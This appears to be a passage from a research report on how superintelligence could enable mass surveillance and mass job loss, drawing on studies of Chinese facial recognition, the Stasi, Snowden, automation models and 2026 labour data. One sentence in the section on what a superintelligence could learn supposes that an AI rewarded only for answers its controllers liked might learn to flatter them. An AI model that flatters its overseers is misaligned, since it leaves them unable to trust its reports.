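False alarms might not undermine deterrence either. A fair court would consider the probability that a flagged person is an organiser, which is only 1 per cent in the first row of the table. Somebody deciding whether to organise a protest would instead compare near-certain detection if they do with a 1 per cent chance of a false accusation if they do not. That difference would still deter most people from organising. A much higher false-alarm rate would weaken the threat, because obedience would offer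 less protection, and punishing loyal people could turn them into opponents. A ruler therefore has some reason to reduce errors, but much less than a court does.

### Encryption and evasion

These estimates assume that the controllers can get hold of what people say. End-to-end encryption makes that harder by scrambling a message so that only the devices at each end can read it. Even a superintelligence might not be able to unscramble it, because good encryption depends on mathematical problems that all known methods would take far too long to solve, and a faster method may not exist.

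Going around encryption would often be easier than breaking it. A phone has to show its owner the readable message, so anyone who breaks into the phone can read it too. If AI could compromise any computer, as Amodei claims, it could defeat encryption in this way. He also thinks cyber defence has some hope of keeping up with attack. He reconciles these views by arguing that if one country has the most powerful AI in the world, others will be unable to defend themselves, even if the technology itself favours neither attack nor defence.

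The value of encryption depends partly on how far the controllers' models are ahead of the public's. If the public can use models only a few months behind, independent engineers can use them to find and repair weaknesses in phones, though the controllers could still exploit each weakness until someone repaired it. The controllers might also order phone makers to give them access, and better defensive software is little help against a government that can dictate what software people install.

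Encryption protects the content of a message but does not by itself hide who contacted whom, or when. Phone movements can also reveal meetings. Schneier describes a search for pairs of phones that move towards each other, switch off, and switch on again an hour later as they move apart. The owners may have turned their phones off to keep a meeting secret, but doing so at the same time makes the meeting easier to detect.

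Evasion works better when many people do it. If only organisers left their phones at home, the missing signal would identify them, but it would reveal very little if tens of millions of people did the same every weekend. People who protect their privacy for their own reasons therefore help to hide those who most need privacy.

People can also disguise what they mean. Some governments censor posts that contain particular words, a method Schneier calls coarse and easy to bypass. An AI that understands context would work out what most substitute words mean. A code that two friends had agreed on away from any microphone would be harder to detect, because their messages could look ordinary. Citizens with their own AI could also send many decoy messages, which would be easy to produce and would cause more false alarms. These methods suit a small group of careful friends better than a mass movement,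 which has to tell strangers where and when to meet.

### One watcher or many

Many governments and large companies, not just a single controller, could carry out surveillance on this scale if they could get the recordings, since they could afford the $260 million a year for reading. Schneier expects companies to spy on people to sell advertising. Google once talked about using the content of people's Gmail messages to personalise advertisements but later stopped. Schneier thinks this was almost certainly because the keywords it collected were of little use to marketers. AI that understood the messages would solve that problem. He predicts that once some companies start, advertisers will demand that the others follow.

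In such a world, a phone maker might know where people go, a messaging service what they write, and a smart-speaker company what they say at home. Together these companies could collect and interpret most people's communications and movements, even if they competed with one another and none of them controlled a superintelligence. Pervasive surveillance is therefore possible without concentrated control.

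Rival governments are a weaker counterexample because each could have concentrated control within its own country. Control would be less concentrated under a government that answered to courts and voters, but that government could still watch everyone if the law allowed it and voters approved.

Concentrated control would affect how surveillance data is used more than how it is collected. A company that reads people's messages to target advertising cannot imprison them. It can still harm them, for instance by selling what it learns to their employers, but they may be able to sue it or switch to a rival that promises more privacy. Under concentrated control, they probably could not sue or switch. A single controller could also combine records that separate companies keep apart. An organiser's messages, journeys and purchases might be revealing only when combined.

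Control of surveillance can also pass quickly from many organizations to a few. A new government could order every company to hand over its archives, then search years of conversations that nobody thought dangerous at the time. East Germany's post office was separate from its secret police, but it had to hand over the mail to them.

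## What existing surveillance has done to dissent and trust

Governments have already used weaker forms of surveillance on millions of people, and researchers have measured some of the effects. The most useful evidence is about cameras, police databases and human informers in China, East Germany and the United States. None of it covers language models that read what people say, but it is still relevant because surveillance strengthens a ruler only if it makes people less able or less willing to resist.

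### Protests and arrests

Police in China tend to buy facial recognition after protests, so places with a lot of it may see more unrest than others even if it works. A direct comparison would therefore be misleading. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) gets around this problem. It combines records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing data, including 28,023 public security contracts with facial-recognition firms. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

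The researchers first confirmed that unrest leads police to buy facial recognition technology. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area larger than a county and smaller than a province) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a quantity varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new officers worked at desks.

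To test whether facial recognition reduced unrest, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which the police cannot control. When protests break out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether people in a given prefecture also protest. If facial recognition works, weather that favours protest should lead to less unrest where the police already have more of the technology. The researchers found this pattern. A stock of facial recognition one standard deviation larger cut the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in both facial recognition and cameras cut it by about half, but cameras alone made no clear difference, which suggests that the police gained more from interpreting images than from collecting them.

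The main weakness is that police purchases of facial recognition, unlike the weather, are not close to random. Police who bought more may also have become better at stopping protests in other ways. The researchers tested several alternative explanations, including past unrest, police hiring and the career ambitions of local leaders, and none accounted for the result. Facial recognition bought by public hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect, so the result probably does not just reflect well-run local governments. But the estimate is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

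They also found that political control helped the AI industry. Firms that won a police contract after a period of unrest had produced about 49 per cent more software two years later, including products for ordinary businesses. A ruler who buys AI to stay in power may therefore help fund the next generation of AI.

Fewer protests could mean that people are afraid, or that the police have already arrested the organisers. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied arrests directly, along with public spending. Xu assumes that dictators often cannot tell committed opponents from people with milder complaints. Arresting everyone would be costly and could provoke a backlash, so dictators spend on welfare and public services to stop the moderates from joining the radicals. If surveillance reveals who the radicals are, the police can arrest them, and the government has less reason to spend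 on everyone else.

Xu tested this theory on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China introduced in stages. The first stage connected population databases to identity scanners in places like hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If a blacklisted person bought a ticket to Beijing to petition the government, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this stage by 2005, and Xu compared later changes in their counties' budgets with changes elsewhere. Spending on public security rose by 11.6 per cent relative to other counties, or by 3.6 per cent after accounting for each county's spending the year before. Spending on welfare and farming grew more slowly than elsewhere. The total shortfall in social spending was about 60 per cent larger than the extra spending on security, so the cost of the police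 does not fully explain it.

The second stage added street cameras. Counties that piloted them detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties, compared with an average of 0.13 per county. The numbers are small because most counties detained nobody in most years, but Xu describes the increase as almost a doubling. The increase remains when Xu excludes Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression is heaviest.

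These results depend on the assumption that counties with and without the system would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Xu found that past political arrests did not predict which counties got the cameras, which makes the assumption more plausible. But the data have gaps. The budget figures end in 2007, only two years after the first stage, and the list of prisoners comes largely from human rights groups, so it may omit arrests they never heard about.

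A government can also punish known opponents without arresting them. In 2004, Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela gave officials a list of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office. Xu cites research that found these voters' earnings fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. In later work on China's social credit system, Xu (2022) explains that officials can restrict critics' access to services by lowering their scores, and reports that local governments have commonly used the system against journalists.

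### Self-censorship and trust

People may also change their behaviour when nobody has threatened to punish them. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the extent of the agency's internet surveillance. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney examined whether people then became more reluctant to read about terrorism on Wikipedia, although doing so is legal. The study covered 48 articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, chosen from a list of terms that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Penney compared the trend in monthly views before and after the revelations and found an immediate drop of more than 30 per cent. Excluding the article on Hamas, which had soared in traffic during two conflicts in Gaza, the drop was just under 25 per cent.

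It is less clear how long the effect lasted. The long-term trend did not change significantly after the drop if the Hamas traffic is included, but without it, views went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) notes that the figures cover only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. This could explain a gradual decline, but not easily a sudden drop in June 2013. Penney also had no true control group, because the news could have affected anyone who used the internet. An earlier study with a similar approach found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by only 5 per cent. There is therefore better evidence that some people censored themselves than there is about how many did.

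Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), so many people would apparently keep reading about them. But a protest movement needs more than its bravest supporters, so it could suffer even if surveillance frightened only a minority.

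A movement also needs people who trust one another, and the Stasi's informers damaged that trust in East Germany. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) compared counties that had different numbers of informers in the 1980s. The central government made nearly all political decisions, but each Stasi district office chose its own surveillance methods. The researchers could therefore compare neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border that had similar histories and policies but different numbers of informers. They used a survey that began in East Germany in June 1990, and grouped respondents by where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell.

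The effects lasted long after the Stasi had gone. In places where the share of informers in the population was one standard deviation higher (more than a third of the average share), people's trust in strangers was 0.1 standard deviations lower in surveys from 2003 and 2008. People there also earned €84 less a month, spent more time unemployed, were less interested in politics and were less likely to say they would vote.

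The comparison would be unreliable if the Stasi recruited more informers in places that were already less trusting. Lichter and colleagues tried to rule this out by accounting for differences between counties, such as how people voted in 1933 and how strong the 1953 uprising was. But the survey began after the Wall fell, so it did not measure how much the same people trusted others before the Stasi watched them.

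Informers made East Germans less trusting for decades, but enough people still acted together to help bring down the state. Opposition grew through the 1980s, and in late 1989 protesters occupied Stasi offices across the country.

Digital surveillance may damage trust less than informers do, because it doesn't require people to spy on their friends. In a talk listed in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu reports that digital and in-person surveillance both deter political participation in China. Xu adds that because digital surveillance is unintrusive, it could expand quickly without much public resistance. If so, a government could frighten people out of politics without making them distrust their neighbours or resent the state as much as East Germans did.

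### The dictator's dilemma

Fear keeps people quiet, but the more a ruler frightens them, the harder it becomes to tell real support from pretence. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. The East German government, for example, did not foresee the uprising that spread across the country in June 1953. Democratic leaders can learn about discontent from elections, a critical press and people who speak freely, but a dictator who suppresses these sources has to find out in some other way.

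AI might make the problem worse if it learns from what frightened people say. Suppose a government trains a system to recognise loyal citizens from their posts. Critics learn which posts get people into trouble and copy what loyal citizens write. The system then classifies many critics as loyal, and its next round of training data contains even more pretence. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace have raised this kind of problem, as has Eddie Yang in work on the limits of AI for authoritarian control.

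Xu found that by 2017 the counties that had piloted street cameras no longer had more political prisoners than the others. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that the remaining ones may have learned to avoid detection, but the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Only the second would be an example of the dilemma, since the first would be a success for the government.

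Noema's *China's 'responsive' authoritarianism* describes the biggest tension in China's digital governance as being between the desire for tighter control and the desire for public engagement. If control becomes too strict, officials may hear fewer complaints about problems they want to fix, such as corruption or bad local services.

Rulers can reduce the dilemma by hiding their repression. Xu argues that people have less reason to conceal their views if repression is hard to see, and that a dictator can publicise a few arrests as a warning and keep the rest quiet. Guo and Kostka write in *Knowing Is Disturbing* that the repressive side of digital control is largely hidden from the public, and that state propaganda helps make it seem normal.

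But secret surveillance does not deter anyone. Wikipedia readers seem to have changed their habits when they learned about the American programme, which was already running. A ruler who wants to frighten people has to let them know they are being watched, but then can't get honest information from them unless they forget it. Secret surveillance can still lead to arrests, but each arrest may teach other people what to hide.

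### What a superintelligence could learn from frightened people

A petitioner who praises the ruling party every day still has to travel to Beijing to deliver a petition, and a superintelligence could watch for the journey. It is easy to pretend to hold an opinion, but hiding an action often means giving it up. Surveillance can therefore prevent the action even if the ruler never finds out who wanted to take it. This makes the dilemma a much smaller obstacle to preventing organised resistance than to finding out what people think.

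The system might also persuade people to confide in it. The Stasi's informers were useful because people thought they were talking to a friend or colleague. If millions of people discussed their problems with an AI assistant, controllers who could read the conversations could collect similar confidences without recruiting informers. This would work only while people trusted the assistant, so the controllers would have to use what they learned carefully.

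Training data from one frightened population may limit a superintelligence less than it limits a simpler system. A superintelligence could learn from other countries how people express discontent. If public praise suddenly became more uniform after a wave of arrests, it could treat the praise as evidence of fear. A human analyst can do this too, but not for every town and topic at once.

The controllers would find it harder to check whether the system's conclusions were right, because they would need cases in which people later revealed what they really thought. If almost everyone behaves loyally until an uprising begins, there will be few such cases, however intelligent the system is. The controllers could relax restrictions in one city and watch what happened, which might give them better information but would also give their opponents a chance to organise.

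A ruler would also have to want the truth. Officials may lose their jobs for reporting bad news, so they often prefer to report success. An AI has no job to protect and could compare their reports with evidence such as satellite pictures or electricity use. But if its controllers trained it by rewarding only the answers they liked, it might learn to flatter them too.

Even a badly informed ruler may be secure, because fear also hides citizens' opinions from one another. Xu explains that people who oppose a regime struggle to coordinate when they do not know how many others agree with them. Even if a superintelligence could not identify every opponent, its controllers could see which cities were growing angry and send police or money before people there realised how many of them agreed. This advantage would shrink if citizens had systems of similar ability and could share information safely,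 so the dictator's dilemma protects citizens less when a few people control the technology than when many have access to it.

### From cameras to superintelligence

The Chinese studies are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. If facial recognition helps the police prevent protests, a system that also understands conversations would probably help them more, but nobody can calculate how much more by extending the trend. Some people, such as workers whose employer has not paid them, protest openly because they want officials to see them, and recognising their faces more accurately would not necessarily stop them. The first improvements in surveillance may deter the people who are easiest to frighten and leave those who are harder to deter. But the effect could grow suddenly if a system became good enough to find organisers before they had recruited anybody.

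Local results can also differ from national ones. Both Chinese studies compare areas under the same national government, which stayed in power throughout, so neither shows that the government would have fallen without the technology. If some organisers moved their activities to places with less surveillance, the national fall in unrest would be smaller than the local comparisons suggest. Surveillance of the whole country would remove that option, so it might suppress more unrest than these studies found. East Germany's government fell despite intense surveillance, but a single case cannot separate the effect of the Stasi from everything else that happened in the 1980s.

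The lasting damage in East Germany is especially hard to extrapolate to AI surveillance, because Lichter and colleagues measured surveillance by the number of human informers, who betrayed people they knew. A superintelligence might make informers unnecessary and leave friendships intact. It might also harm trust more than the Stasi did, if people came to suspect that every device in a friend's home was listening. We can't tell from the German results which is more likely.

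All these systems depended on people to enforce the rules, so the measured effects partly reflect what police officers missed or chose to ignore. The studies cannot show how a population would behave if machines also enforced the rules.

The governments also needed the people they were watching. East Germany built the Berlin Wall after about 2.7 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, had left. Chinese county leaders' promotions depend on local stability, so they have their own reason to avoid unrest. Xu assumes that they will buy people's cooperation when they cannot identify opponents. A government that could run the economy without most of its citizens might use the same information differently.

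## How superintelligence could bring mass job loss

A superintelligence could make most workers unnecessary by doing their jobs more cheaply. "Job loss" covers several changes that do not always happen together, and some would hurt workers much more than others.

### Tasks, jobs and wages

A machine displaces someone from a task when it takes over something that person used to do. An accountant whose software now checks invoices has lost that task but may keep the job and spend more time advising clients. So people can lose tasks without becoming unemployed or earning less.

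Labour's share of national income can fall even when wages rise. If national income triples from 100 to 300 while total wages grow from 60 to 90, workers earn 50 per cent more, but their share drops from 60 to 30 per cent.

Falling wages lead to unemployment when pay drops below what people can live on, the legal minimum or what they could get in benefits. Economic models of full automation usually assume that everyone works at whatever wage the market offers, so they predict a collapse in wages but not the high unemployment that would come with it in a real economy.

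Economists who study automation tend to treat each job as a bundle of tasks. When machines take over a task, the people who did it compete for other work, which lowers pay. But cheaper production also makes the economy richer, and people spend part of the gain on things that still need human labour, which raises pay. For example, if software drafts a law firm's routine contracts, clients may buy more advice and the lawyers may earn more, but the lawyers have to look for other work if the software also gives the advice.

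### A race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) applies this approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can perform every task humans can. It ranks tasks by complexity, measured by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. In the model, machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. That level rises exponentially over time. The tasks also depend on one another. A hospital, for example, cannot make up for missing nurses by hiring more accountants.

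In this model, a unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour and with machines able to do about 61 per cent of tasks. If the amount of capital never changed, labour would lose its advantage once machines could do about 82 per cent. So many people would then compete for the remaining tasks that some would go back to work that machines can do, and everyone would earn only what a machine earns. Wages would collapse even though nearly a fifth of tasks still needed people.

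Wages can fall suddenly. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then drop by about 85 per cent before machines can do 91 per cent of them.

Investment pushes wages up. New factories and data centres make labour scarcer relative to capital, so wages can keep rising if people build enough of them to keep up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate this race in four scenarios:

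| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, so some always remain | Rise steadily, while output grows about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI in 5 years | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
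| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, the model's formulas give a final wage about 64 per cent below the starting level, while the economy ends up growing by 18 per cent a year.

Other assumptions change these results. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, labour eventually loses its advantage even if some tasks always need people. If AI also speeds up research, wages can rise again after the collapse because new technology makes every hour of work more productive. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of the most skilled may earn more and more while everyone else's pay falls to what it costs to have a machine do the same work.

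### What an hour of work is worth

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks where wages would settle in the long run. He assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit and that AI, given enough of it, can do all economically valuable work, including physical work through machines. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to grow, from supplementary work, which can stay the same while everything else expands. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. He concludes that AI will eventually do all bottleneck work, at least alongside people, because any bottleneck left to people alone would become more and more valuable until it was worth using computing power to do it. People may keep some supplementary work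 to themselves, but only because they do it too cheaply for automation to be worthwhile.

A worker's wage then approaches the value of the computing power needed to replace them. The wage stays above zero because employing a person frees computers for other work, but it stops rising with the economy. Human labour adds a fixed amount to a growing total output, so workers' share of income falls towards zero.

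Labour's share of income could take a long time to fall below 1 per cent. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and he equates a person's labour with 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. On these figures, computing power would have to grow between 800,000 and 800 million times before his formula guaranteed a share that low for 8 billion people. If AI needed less computing power than a brain to do the same work, the share would fall sooner.

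Suppose someone earns $30 an hour, and a machine becomes able to do an hour of the same work for $2 of computing. Employers then have no reason to pay a person more than about $2 an hour. The worker can look for another job, but if machines can do that work just as cheaply, the same limit applies. If the cost of computing halves, the limit falls to $1.

Prices would fall too, which would make the loss smaller than it looks. A table that takes ten hours to make and needs only labour costs $300 when labour costs $30 an hour. It costs $20 once machines do the work, so someone on $2 an hour can still buy it with ten hours' pay. Housing is different because it needs land. Rent of $900 a month takes 30 hours to earn at $30 an hour but 450 hours at $2, far more than a full-time job provides in a month. Unless rents fell as well, the worker would be much poorer.

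This helps explain why Restrepo expects total wages to be higher after AGI, while Korinek and Suh expect them to collapse. Restrepo argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least as much in total. But he compares the new economy with one that has no computing power. Korinek and Suh start with workers who already earn more because they use machines, and the collapse returns wages to the level of an economy that never automated anything. People in an AI-free zone could keep their present standard of living only if they could still afford the land, energy and equipment they use today. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if AI companies compete with workers for other scarce resources, although he expects AI to increase the supply of many of these.

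Some workers can also suffer large losses that don't show up in total wages. If a shortage of computing power limits automation, Restrepo expects people to move gradually from one kind of work to another. If computing power is plentiful but automation has to wait for the software to be invented, whole groups of workers could lose much of their pay as soon as a new system works.

### Why well-paid work might survive

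Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect that people could still find useful work if AI became better at everything, but it does not guarantee that they could live on the pay. It is the standard reply to fears of full automation, and it holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system drafts contracts 100 times as fast as a person and translates letters 10 times as fast. The person should translate, because the AI's lead is smaller there. But an hour of human translation saves only six minutes of the AI's time, so if the system costs $2 an hour to run, the person's hour of work is worth 20 cents.

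Bottlenecks are a better reason for optimism, at least for a while. If AI does 99 steps of a process and a person has to do the last one, that person's work can become very valuable. Superintelligence, as defined here, covers nearly all cognitive tasks, so many of the remaining bottlenecks would be physical. A system that can design excellent robots still needs factories to build millions of them, and until those factories exist, electricians and nurses might earn more than ever. Their advantage would shrink as displaced office workers retrained for the same jobs, and their high wages would give the owners of AI a strong reason to build the robots.

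Some customers may want a person even when a machine does the job equally well. Restrepo doubts that many would insist on one if an AI therapist matched the best in the world, knew its patient perfectly and never got tired. This is a good argument when people are paying for a result, such as a correct diagnosis. It is weaker for a priest, a live singer or a football match, where people are paying partly for the presence of human beings. Korinek and Suh call work that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after full automation becomes possible.

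The labour share will depend heavily on how much people spend on such services. If they always spent a tenth of their income on human labour, the labour share would stay at about a tenth and wages would grow with the economy. Restrepo's prediction that the labour share falls towards zero assumes that enough computing power can replace even the human touch. Nobody knows how people would spend their money if they were far richer than they are today.

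Past automation is a good guide to what happens when machines can do some of what people do, but a much weaker one to what happens when they can do nearly all of it. Machines have displaced workers for two centuries, but wages have still risen, and new technology has created jobs that people could do better than machines. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for example, is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and trying again. A machine with all the underlying abilities could take new jobs as soon as they appeared. Amodei adds that AI is advancing faster than earlier technologies and across many kinds of mental work at once, so displaced workers have fewer similar jobs to move to.

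### The job market in 2026

In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The most detailed early evidence also concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, for firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people each month from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks language models could take over.

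Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. In the data to July 2025, this gap was 15 per cent. Employers mainly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

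Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and it grew by about 4 per cent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so this was not mass job loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap among young workers. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Exposed and less exposed occupations had begun to diverge in some ways before ChatGPT was released.

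Economists at Google blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026), but the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Remote work is another possible explanation. People can do many AI-exposed jobs from home, and companies may be reluctant to hire beginners whom they cannot train in person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap remains when they account for remote work. However, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people could do an occupation remotely.

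Fairlie and Wu used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to examine June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting recent graduates who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

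Both studies could be right. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which would reduce young people's employment in exposed occupations without raising graduate unemployment. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* gives a different reason to doubt that AI is the main cause. Unemployment has also risen over the last three years among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations.

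Evidence from the autumn mostly suggests that jobs have become harder to find, with little sign of mass dismissals. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, reports that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations, especially among young workers. People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs but are not losing their jobs any faster. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be affecting hiring more than unemployment. However, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no clear effect of AI on employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

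Economists at Goldman Sachs examined more than 15,000 people who lost their jobs between 2016 and 2025. The survey had no question about whether AI was responsible, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after AI-related layoffs*, so the bank inferred it from each person's occupation and industry and from whether the employer had abolished the position. Those it classed as probably displaced by AI since 2025 took about a month longer than others to find work and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The bank found no significant difference for job losses before 2023, which makes AI a more plausible cause. But 2025 is a short period, and other problems in the same industries could have had a similar effect.

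The total effect still looks small. Goldman estimates that AI reduces US job growth by about 16,000 a month, with 25,000 jobs lost to replacement and 9,000 gained because AI makes workers more useful (IBTimes UK, *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley*, 2026). That is about 0.1 per cent of the workforce a year. Counts of layoffs vary more. Goldman attributes 208,000 job cuts to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (People Matters, *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023*, 2026). Employers blamed AI for 120,136 planned cuts in the first nine months of 2026 (IBTimes UK, *'AI Labor Disruption'*, 2026), though an employer may prefer to blame AI when the real problem is weak sales.

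Companies that use AI are often growing. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms, in which those that invested most in AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 per cent in the two years after adopting it. This does not prove that AI creates jobs, because successful firms can afford both more AI and more staff. They may also take business from competitors, which then hire fewer people.

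Forecasts for the next few years differ widely. Goldman expects AI to displace about 9 per cent of American workers over a decade, though many of them would find other jobs. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, quoted in IBTimes UK, expects net job losses of less than 2 to 4 per cent over five years. Amodei forecasts much larger losses, but only in entry-level office work, and the five-year period he gave is not over.

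These numbers can't establish what a superintelligence would do. Today's systems still need people to direct and check much of their work, so the data measure what happens when AI takes over only some tasks. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, wages rise at first, as they do under business as usual, so one would expect a healthy labour market early on in either case. Bad figures would be inconclusive too, because wages can collapse after a burst of automation and later recover. A better test would look at occupations where AI can already do the whole job for less than a person costs. If pay there stayed well above the cost of the AI for years, that would be strong evidence against the idea of a wage limit.

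### Whether job loss needs concentrated control

Both models produce these results without a monopoly or a dictator, so mass job loss is possible without concentrated control. Korinek and Suh assume a market with no imperfections, and Restrepo assumes competition. Companies replace people because machines are cheaper, and a company that kept its workers would lose customers to rivals that switched to machines.

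A monopoly might slow job loss. When several companies sell the work of equally capable systems, competition pushes the price of an hour of machine work towards its $2 cost. A monopolist that charges five times cost raises the most a person can earn for the same work to $10 an hour. Someone in a poorer country who does that work for $6 an hour would keep the job under the monopoly but lose it under competition. An employer who used to pay $30 an hour would save $20 under the monopoly instead of $28, and the monopolist would take the other $8.

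The protection would be temporary. If computing costs halved every year and the monopolist kept charging five times cost, the most a competing worker could earn would fall from $10 to $2 in a little over two years. The monopolist might also cut its price to win more business, which would lower that maximum further. Workers might earn less than the maximum if the monopolist used its system to take over whole industries and became the only large employer left.

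Competition also makes it hard for anyone to slow automation deliberately. Korinek and Suh examine a government that slows it in the 20-year scenario, starting around year 14. Wages then keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually loses almost all of what it could have produced. One company among many could not slow automation alone, because its rivals would keep automating. A single controller could, but would have little reason to sacrifice so much income for other people's wages unless those people had some way to force the decision.

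Concentrated ownership matters more to who receives the income. Korinek and Suh's model has one representative household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so it recovers any lost wages as capital income. Real households own different amounts of capital. For example, 100 households that earn equal wages might have a total income of 100, of which 60 is wages, and full automation might raise the total to 1,000 while wages fall to 20. If the households own equal shares of the capital, each one's income rises from 1 to 10, but if one household owns all the capital, it ends up with about 980 while the income of each of the others falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

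Ownership could be unequal even without concentrated control, since thousands of competing shareholders could own all the machines while most people owned none. But concentrated control could make the inequality worse. Korinek and Suh expect chips and data centres to earn very high returns while they are scarce, and ordinary returns once people have built enough of them. A group that could stop others from building more could keep those high returns for itself.

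How widely ownership is spread might also affect how many jobs survive. A million prosperous families would want far more teachers, musicians and waiters than one very rich family could use. If human service is the main work left, spreading the income widely could preserve more jobs.

Replacing all the lost wages in the example would take only about 4 per cent of the rich household's new income. But if that household controlled a superintelligence, nobody could force it to pay, and the other 99 households would depend on its generosity.

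## What citizens can demand when their labour is not needed

Rulers and owners need other people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and mostly obey the law. Because people can refuse, they can ask for something in return, which is partly why so many of them now have votes, schools and pensions. A superintelligence could weaken that bargaining power by replacing most people's work and by letting its controllers anticipate resistance.

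### Why elites have shared power

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that the elites of nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer people the vote, despite the likelihood of higher taxes on themselves, because they feared revolution and could not prevent it with promises of redistribution. An elite can stop paying once the crowds leave the streets, and the crowds know this. The vote is harder to take back, and it lets people set taxes even when nobody is threatening to revolt.

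Unrest also stopped production, as Carvalho points out, and elites who needed skilled and healthy workers had their own reasons to support public education and health care.

Suppose protesters demand a share of a country's wealth, and the elite can concede, repress the protest or ignore it. Conceding would cost the elite £20 billion a year. Repression would cost £30 billion a year, with £10 billion going on police and soldiers and £20 billion lost in production while workers were on strike or in prison. Ignoring the protest would carry an even chance of an uprising that cost £60 billion a year, for an average cost of £30 billion. Conceding is the cheapest choice, even for an elite that cares nothing for the protesters, and the same would be true of any concession that cost less than £30 billion a year.

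Now suppose AI does the work and watches the population. Strikes no longer halt production and the police need few staff, so the elite would lose only 1 by repressing the protest. It would also lose only 1 by ignoring the protest, because an uprising is less likely to succeed and would do less damage. It would still lose 20 by conceding. A selfish elite will now refuse that concession, even though it is no crueller than before, and the protesters can hope for a concession worth 1 at most.

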